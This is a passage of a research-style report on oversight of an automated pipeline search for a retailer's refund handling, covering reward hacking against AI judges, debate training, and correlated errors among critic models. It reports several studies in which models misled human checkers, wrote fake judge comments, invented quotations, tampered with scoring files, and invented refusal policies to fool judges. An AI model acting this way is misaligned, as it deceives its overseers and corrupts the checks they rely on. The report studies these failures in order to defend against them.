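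But the report could also have failed. Ordinary prompts may include few bad plans for the model to praise, so the sampled responses might have contained little flattery. The report might have listed the change in tone below more frequent changes in formatting, or described the new version as "warmer and more supportive", which would have sounded like an improvement. The people deciding whether to release the update would have had to weigh even a clear warning against evidence that users liked it.

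The retailer could prepare for such a conflict by deciding in advance which reported differences should block deployment. For example, if a report shows one pipeline refusing or closing claims that another pays, the retailer could require an employee to read those tickets before it deploys either pipeline, however good the closing rate looks.

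## Does the help survive optimization against the judge?

Most of the experiments on critics and debates used candidates that nobody had tuned to win the judge's approval. A search that keeps whatever the refunds manager approves does select for that approval. If the manager decides with a critic's help, the search optimizes against them both, so it favours any pipeline that gets past them, whether or not that pipeline treats customers properly.

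A simple model shows how an aid can pass a test and fail later. Suppose 20% of the pipelines that a generator writes are sound, 79% have obvious flaws, and 1% have hidden flaws that the critic and manager nearly always miss. With the critic's help, the manager approves 80% of the sound pipelines, 5% of the obviously flawed ones and 95% of those with hidden flaws. The manager approves sound pipelines less often than those with hidden flaws because sound pipelines sometimes do things that look bad, such as sending hard tickets to staff. In this first batch, the manager approves only 6% of all flawed pipelines, so the critic seems excellent. Now suppose each new round of the search copies pipelines in proportion to how often the manager approves them.

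| Rounds of search | Share of pipelines that are sound | Share the manager approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 21% |
| 1 | 77% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 81% |
| 10 | 78% | 83% |
| 20 | 39% | 89% |

The critic helps a lot at first, and the obvious flaws almost disappear within three rounds. After that, hidden flaws become more common, but the approval rate keeps rising, so the retailer sees no sign of trouble.

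*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold. Beyond it, further optimization distorts a model's output without improving its true quality. But true quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Experiments are needed to show which of these patterns occurs when a judge has help.

### Training on human approval

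*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in people. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a stand-in for human ratings. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about the QuALITY stories and another to write programs. Thirty-five readers took up to three minutes to check each answer, and ten computing or electronics students took up to ten minutes to check each program.

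After training, people approved the models' story answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and their programs 14 points more often, but the share that was correct barely changed. On problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, Wen and colleagues found that people wrongly approved 29.6% of the programs before training and 47.9% after. For the story answers, the figure rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one stand-in for human ratings and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

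In the programming experiment, people mostly checked programs by trying a few simple inputs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all the tests that people wrote themselves, even though the model had never seen those tests. These programs were also harder to read. Models that were rewarded for being correct misled people far less often.

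Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the story experiments. The code cut the stories so short that, in 86–88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from what remained. The stand-in that assigned the rewards was given none of the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

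Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story settings with a newer model, full stories and other fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. They did not repeat the human tests or the programming experiment, although the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that cutting inputs is common in practice and that people with little time cannot check long documents either.

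The critique makes the story results weak evidence about ordinary training. It also helps show that the danger is greatest when the judge cannot see the evidence, because that is when a generator has the most to gain from sounding right. A manager who approves pipelines from a critic's report without opening any tickets is in much the same position as the stand-in that never saw the story.

### Google DeepMind's debate training

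A debate could reduce this danger, because a critic that sees a flaw has a reason to show it to the judge. In August 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton and their colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.)

They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so a weaker system was then supervising a stronger one, as people may have to do with future AI.

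In the comparison condition, the model wrote a solution as the generator, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of votes for the solution, and the critic's was the share against it. Six votes for the solution, for example, gave the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards did not depend on the correct answers, which the researchers used for measurement.

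To track the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of right solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Accuracy can make a bad judge look good. If 75% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts 95% of them at random will be correct 72.5% of the time, but its MCC will be 0.

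Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. The generator's accuracy rose, peaked and then declined. The generator had learned to put comments in its solutions written as if by the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

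With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A third version, rewarded for matching the true answers, reached 77.3%. Using the unrounded figures, debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

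of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge alone.

The gain at the peak is only about two points. It comes from four training runs with debate, three without it and one with true answers. The statistical analysis also treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, so it overstates how certain the difference is.

But comparing peaks makes training without a critic look better than it would be in practice, because the researchers needed the true answers to find each peak. A developer without those answers could easily train past the peak and end up with a much worse model, so the plateau is more useful than the two extra points.

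### How the critic took over

In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The main results depend on limits of 50, 100 or 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think debate training probably teaches the players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. But a short limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

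Even with the limit, the critics mixed real objections with bold type, capital letters and claims of catastrophic errors. Instructing the critic to be honest did not help. One version of the instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because that brought more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic often invented quotations. Letting the generator reply to the critique made the weaker judge more reliable but made no difference with the normal judge.

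Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a dishonest critic because they discard it after training and keep only the generator. They compare it to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. But the refunds manager would read the critique to choose a pipeline, so a critic that has learned to shout and invent quotations may be worse than no critic.

The results also come from an AI judge working on mathematics, where each answer is clearly right or wrong. They do not show how long a human judge would stay reliable, or what would happen in disputes about how to treat customers.

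### Two experiments with different results

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained debaters in a similar way but ended up with a much less reliable judge. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The critic learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate. In the longer version of the debate, it agreed with the solution until the last turn, then condemned it when the generator could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the generator's accuracy kept rising and finished above that of a model trained without a critic.

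Training can still work with such a judge because it compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the right attempts still get more reward on average. But if a manager who had become that suspicious reviewed 16 finalists, of which four were sound, they would approve an average of 0.8 sound pipelines and 0.6 flawed ones. Debate can therefore produce better candidates while making the judge worse at choosing among them.

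The length of the critiques may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Wells and colleagues allowed 768 tokens per turn, several times the 150-word limit in Google DeepMind's study. Giving the critic the last word cannot alone explain the difference, because Google DeepMind's main experiment did that too. Google DeepMind's researchers instead attribute the difference to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its easier problems and judge the solutions well, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it artificially by limiting how long it could reason. Wells and colleagues show curves from only one random starting point and say they put more work into the prompts for debate than for the comparison. The two studies also used different models and judges, so none of these explanations is certain.

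Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, did not train anything. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side submitted the best of several attempts, as rated by a weaker judge. This is the closest of the three experiments to a pipeline search, which also generates many candidates and keeps the winners. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom among N, the chance that it wins a best-of-n selection is

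(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

Of 50 solutions, the one the judge ranks highest has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. As n grows, the choice depends more on the judge's ranking.

On programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone made them more likely to win but less likely to be correct. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most effective critiques made almost no further difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Letting the generator reply helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

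Gould and colleagues call the evidence on optimizing critics inconclusive, because they used only 28 problems and the generator may not have faced enough pressure to find weaknesses in the ordinary critic. In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, training with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. These results are compatible, because a model that trains for a long time can learn ways around a fixed critic that would almost never appear among 50 samples.

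A pipeline search probably lies between the two. It may try only a few dozen candidates, but its coding agent can study failures and deliberately write something new. So a fixed critic may work for the first few rounds, as in Gould and colleagues' experiment, and then fail.

### Keeping the aid out of the search

Automated searches already exploit their judges. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a defect-finding agent raised its score by matching the judge's preferred wording, without becoming more precise at finding defects. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), a search used reward hacking to get perfect scores on 30 security tasks on which the original harness scored 46.7. The system now restores the scoring files after every edit and keeps a separate set of tasks away from the coding agent. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* goes further and adds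 the grading tests to the environment only after the agent has finished.

The retailer could similarly protect its critics by hiding their reports from the search, so that the coding agent cannot learn what the critics detect. Some current systems do the opposite. *JET* (2026), for example, uses a fixed judge's written diagnoses to guide its search.

Hiding the reports may make the search less effective. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), separate feedback on each aspect of the agent's work led to improvements on new tasks. When the researchers reduced this feedback to a single score, performance on new tasks fell below the starting level, although they tried each arrangement only twice. But logs of earlier runs are much more useful to a search than AI-written summaries, which lowered the best result from 41.3% to 38.7% in the test by Lee and colleagues.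 The retailer could therefore let the agent read the logs and one critic's reports while hiding the reports that the manager will use. The agent would still have useful feedback, but the retailer would need an extra critic.

Hiding the text is not enough if the manager's verdicts still decide which pipelines survive. The model at the start of this section used only approvals, and the hidden flaws spread anyway. Each approval or rejection gives the search at most one bit of information, so 60 verdicts give it at most 60 bits, which is fairly little. It would be much more dangerous to train an AI to imitate the manager and let the search consult it thousands of times, as RLHF does with its model of human ratings. Having the manager compare two pipelines at a time might not help either. When Google DeepMind's judge had to pick the better of two solutions, the generator learned to exploit it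 even faster.

A second safeguard is to keep one critic out of the search and use it only for the final choice. Once a search has selected for a critic's approval, that approval can be misleadingly high, just as a validation score can. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), for example, prompts tuned with an ensemble of AI judges gained only 0.99 points when one judge scored them alone and lost 0.78 with another. A fresh judge can also confirm a real improvement. When *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* rescored 12 new tasks with a judge from a different developer, the gain was larger (0.129 instead of 0.069).

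But the same tricks may also fool a held-back critic. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against a judge that reasons before giving a score. The model learned to refuse a request, invent a policy that forbade it, and praise its own refusal. This fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, into rating the small model's creative writing above a baseline model's about 90% of the time. The manager should therefore open some tickets even if the held-back critic finds nothing wrong.

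The retailer also can't use that critic to improve the pipelines. It should probably hold back its best critic, because Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That leaves weaker critics for the search. The retailer can also use the held-back critic properly only once. Suppose the critic misses a hidden flaw 10% of the time, and the retailer reruns the search whenever the critic flags one. If every search produces a flawed pipeline and the misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten pipelines will pass.

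The third safeguard is to limit the number of rounds. In the model at the start of this section, stopping after three rounds would leave 92% of the pipelines sound, compared with 39% after 20. The manager can't tell from approvals when to stop, because they rise throughout. Experienced staff could check a few pipelines from each round against tickets that neither the search nor the critics have seen. The retailer should stop if those results start to fall while approvals keep rising.

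These checks take staff time, and a small sample may not reveal the change until several rounds later. Stopping early can also lose real improvements. Google DeepMind's debate training took longer to reach its peak than training without a critic, so a limit that suits one search may be too short for another. For refund pipelines, where a bad choice costs customers money, the retailer should probably accept a slightly less polished pipeline.

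## Do critics and generators make the same mistakes?

Even if the retailer keeps a critic out of the search, the critic may approve a bad pipeline because it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the pipeline. If both have learned to treat a closed ticket as a success, the critic will approve the pipeline that closes tickets early, however carefully the retailer hides the critic's reports.

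A critic can lack independence in three ways. It may misjudge the same cases that the generator gets wrong. It may rate its own model family's work more highly than other critics do. Or it may collude with the generator, the danger that Drexler's conditions address. The first two problems can arise without intent, so even an honest critic can have them. Collusion needs a different kind of test, in which researchers train models to cover for one another and check whether a monitor detects it.

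### How often both are wrong

Suppose a pipeline mishandles 20 tickets in 100 and a critic misjudges 10 in 100. A mishandled ticket goes unreported when both are wrong about it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this kind of overlap:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. In this example, the first term is 2% and the second is ρ times 12%. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller error rate, which is 10%.

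| Error correlation | Both wrong | Mishandled tickets that the critic catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 18 of 20 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 15 of 20 |
| 0.67 (the maximum here) | 10% | 10 of 20 |

The critic is 90% accurate in every row, so the retailer can't work out from accuracy alone how many mishandled tickets it will catch. The formula is exact only if every ticket has a right answer. It predicts future overlap only if the retailer measured the error rates and the correlation on tickets like the future ones.

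For a group of critics, a formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent critics that would carry the same weight:

effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Nine critics with a correlation of 0.4 between each pair are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.4), or about 2.1, independent critics. The retailer can't raise this effective number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, by adding more critics. Here that limit is 2.5. The formula assumes that the critics are about equally accurate, that each pair is about equally correlated, and that the retailer averages their verdicts or counts votes. It is only a rough guide to the chance that at least one critic reports a flaw, which matters more to a manager who checks every report.

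### Similar mistakes in stronger models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 models on multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

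Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

As models improve, a generator and a critic can make fewer mistakes in common even if their errors become more correlated. Suppose each errs on 20% of cases, with a correlation of 0.25. Both are then wrong on 8% of cases. If better models cut each error rate to 5% while the correlation rises to 0.5, both are wrong on only 2.6%. The retailer would have fewer bad outcomes, but the critic would be less useful because it would miss 53% of the generator's mistakes, up from 40%.

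Shared errors can also look like favouritism, because a judge that holds the same false belief as the writer will mark the writer's mistake as correct, whoever the writer is. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers to hard exam questions without an answer key. A judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, scores rose with the judge's similarity to the model it was marking, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The evidence is correlational, though, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

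### Whether reading a model's internals helps

Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. If so, a critic that used their internal activity could be more independent than one that used only their answers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families. They asked pairs of models whether the same claims were true, and counted how often both labelled a false claim true. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true.

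The two models both accepted the same false claim in 13.3% of cases when judged by their answers, and in 9.1% when judged by probes, after the two methods were adjusted to answer "true" equally often. Nearly all of this improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the extra overlap from correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples, unlike the models' answers.

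Choosing models from different families helped little. With one kind of probe, the error correlation averaged 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair matters much more than whether the two models come from the same family.

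These models judged fixed claims that none of them had written. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work, as a critic does with a pipeline.

### Nine judges with the weight of two

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effective number directly. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences. They decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gave an effective number of 2.18. Two similar datasets and a test of choosing between AI responses produced much the same result:

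| Task | Effective number of judges | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first dataset | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second dataset | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better AI response | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Without known answers, the retailer can't tell which single judge is best, so a vote is still a reasonable choice. But nine votes add much less certainty than they seem to. On the first dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges had been independent, the error rate would have been about 0.02%.

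Shared mistakes also affect a manager who needs only one critic to flag an error. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent judges with the same average error rate would all be wrong on about one pair in 25,000.

Some of the correlation may come from ambiguous sentences, for which the most common human label is hardly a right answer. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness to the models' replies made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93. The two most correlated judges were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers.

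Small models show a similar limit. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had them mark answers with the correct answer provided. The best judges were right about 89% of the time, and combining three of them added only 0.06 points.

### Favouring the family's own work

If a Gemma judge rates Gemma responses highly, they may simply be good. To separate preference from quality, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared judges on the same family's work:

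preference = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other judges

The study used four open model families and 9,312 judgments, and no model judged its own responses. In head-to-head comparisons, Gemma's judge gave Gemma's responses 54.3% support, while the other three judges gave the same responses 45.9% on average. All four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The more obvious method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Yi's judge look unbiased because Yi's responses were the weakest, which hid the extra support its judge gave them.

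Judges may prefer their own family's responses partly because the wording is familiar. On average, they assigned each word fragment in those responses about twice the probability they assigned to fragments in other families' responses. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues don't treat that as proof that familiarity causes the preference. A critic might therefore favour a pipeline's messages because they resemble what the critic would have written.

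Other tests suggest that the size of the preference depends heavily on the task and on how researchers measure it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer only because it can't solve the problem, and might choose the same answer from another model. The paper corrects for this by comparing the judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found little or no preference when four models revised text to follow instructions that can be checked. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

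Even a modest preference for models from the judge's own company can change a choice between close candidates. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted part of the patient's question from each of 50 medical conversations and tested whether four models detected that information was missing. Models from the same four companies judged the replies. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, a judge from the same company raised GPT-5.5's chance of a good mark by about ten percentage points. Removing that judge changed which model looked safest.

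Removing a company's own judge does not correct leniency that all the judges share. In a sample of 50 replies, the four judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. Part of the gap between the judges and the stricter clinician therefore reflects disagreement between clinicians. But if every judge is too lenient, adding more judges will not fix that, just as adding vendors that sell model calls did not remove the bias they shared.

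### Does a ranking survive a change of judge?

The retailer needs to compare whole pipelines, and errors on single tickets might cancel out over hundreds of tickets. Han and Kim (2026) tested this idea on complete AI systems in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They took 4,000 comparisons among nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous AI responses to their request and vote for the better one. Five models from three companies judged the same pairs of responses, each in both orders. If a judge's choice changed with the order, Han and Kim counted a tie.

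Before collecting the main results, Han and Kim registered a prediction that judges would often disagree with individual votes but still rank the systems much as the voters did. The judges did disagree with many votes, but their rankings also varied considerably from judge to judge. The nine systems form 36 pairs, and the table shows how many each judge ranked in the opposite order from the voters. For the 23 pairs where the voters had a clear favourite, it also shows how often the judge agreed with them when it found a clear winner. The last column shows how strongly each judge favoured its own company's systems over other companies', relative to the voters.

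| Judge | Pairs ranked the opposite way | Clear verdicts that matched the voters' | Extra support for its own company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 of 23 | −14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 22 of 23 | +19 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 17 of 19 | +13 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 15 of 17 | +17 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 7 of 14 | −4 points (could be chance) |

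A judge's brand is also a poor guide to which systems it will favour. Two Claude judges favoured Anthropic's systems, but the third marked them down. The Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine systems, while the voters ranked it seventh. GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's.

Han and Kim then tested the common precaution of accepting a conclusion only if a judge from another company reaches it too. Among the three cheaper judges, this raised the average share of conclusions that matched the voters' from 80% to 90%, but the whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna and Haiku agreed on a clear winner for only eight of the 23 pairs, and were right about seven of them. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 and were wrong about one, so checking one against the other filtered out no mistakes.

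A retailer that asks a second company's critic to repeat the comparison will learn most if the two critics disagree, because at least one of them must then be wrong. If they agree, the retailer still doesn't know whether both are good judges and whether they share a mistake.

Collecting more verdicts did not make up for a judge that was poorly matched to the voters. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reproduce the voters' choice reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs. With up to 100 verdicts, Opus still failed on eight pairs, Sonnet on six and Luna on 16. Running the critic on more tickets will reduce random error, but it won't change the critic's standard for a good refund.

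A serious objection to treating the voters as right is that they were ordinary users stating a preference, while larger models may give more weight to correctness than to presentation. Opus and Sonnet could therefore be better judges than the table suggests. Individual votes are also noisy. The three cheaper judges all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the comparisons where each chose a winner, against an expected 3.5% if their disagreements were independent, but some of those votes were probably odd choices. Han and Kim also cite an analysis by the Arena team which found that when twelve judges were unanimous, the voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time. Those disagreements could also reflect either shared errors by the judges or odd votes.

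The experiment has other limits. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor results, and the benefit of a second judge depended entirely on Luna. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, though they say the reason was practical. The finding that rankings can change with the judge is more secure than any particular judge's position. The retailer's nearest equivalent of the voters would be experienced staff who compare how two pipelines handled the same tickets. A small set of their verdicts would show which critic's judgments fit the retailer's standards.

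### More effort or another reviewer

The retailer could also give its existing critic more time to think. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this on code changes, including some that resemble the early closer because they pass the official tests but don't do the job. Three Claude models reviewed 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. Stricter tests and a check of every label had established that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests.

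| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, although the difference for Sonnet could be due to chance. Raising effort from low to high changed the acceptance rate by 16 to 27 points, while switching between these models at high effort changed it by at most six. The models come from the same developer, so a reviewer from another developer might make more difference.

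At every setting, the reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. They wrongly rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, so they were far more likely to miss a flaw than to invent one. However, the labels on 32 of the 55 wrong changes are open to dispute, because the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Without those 32 changes, the data no longer statistically support a benefit from extra effort.

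A second reviewer could help, depending on how far its errors overlap with the first one's. Suppose one accepts 45% of wrong changes and the other accepts 51%, and the retailer investigates whenever either objects. If their errors were independent, both would accept 23% of the wrong changes. With a correlation of 0.4, close to Kohli's average, both would accept 33%, compared with 45% for the first reviewer alone.

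### How to choose a set of critics

Since neither brand nor overall accuracy shows how far two critics overlap, the retailer should measure the overlap on planted flaws. Suppose it has bought critic A and is considering two others. It tests all three on the same 200 flaws:

| Critic | Flaws it misses | Flaws that both it and critic A miss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | – |
| B | 30 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 8 |

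Critic C misses more flaws than B but is the better partner for A, because A and C together miss only 8 flaws, while A and B together miss 20. The retailer needs a large set for this test, since only the 30 flaws that A misses can be used to measure what a second critic would add. Employees should write many of the flaws, because a set written entirely by a model may contain only flaws that similar models already check for.

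The retailer can find some shared errors even without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues suggest giving each critic a claim and its opposite separately, such as "this customer was owed a refund" and "this customer was not owed a refund". If two critics both accept both claims, they must share an error. In the researchers' tests, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes. It misses cases where both critics accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

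The retailer could make the critics' errors less alike by varying what each critic sees. Kohli's judges all read the same sentences, and changing their instructions did not make them more independent. One critic might read the pipeline's code, another its conversations with customers, and a third the complaints and reopened tickets that followed. A conversation that ends with a polite request for documents may fool every critic that reads it, but the complaint a week later shows that the customer never got the refund. Shen and colleagues cite research in which reviewers that ran code and reviewers that only read it had complementary strengths and worked best together. The retailer can use the planted flaws to test whether the same holds for refund pipelines.

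Finally, the retailer should weight agreement by the effective number of critics, not the actual number. Kohli recommends caution when the effective number is less than half the actual number. For five critics, this happens when their average correlation exceeds 0.25.

Suppose a quarter of the finalists are sound, and each critic passes 90% of sound pipelines and 40% of flawed ones. If nine independent critics all passed a pipeline, the chance that it was sound would be 99.8%. If the critics' correlation is 0.4, their nine approvals are worth roughly 2.1 independent approvals, and the chance is only about 65%. Approval from two independent critics would give the manager almost as much assurance (63%).
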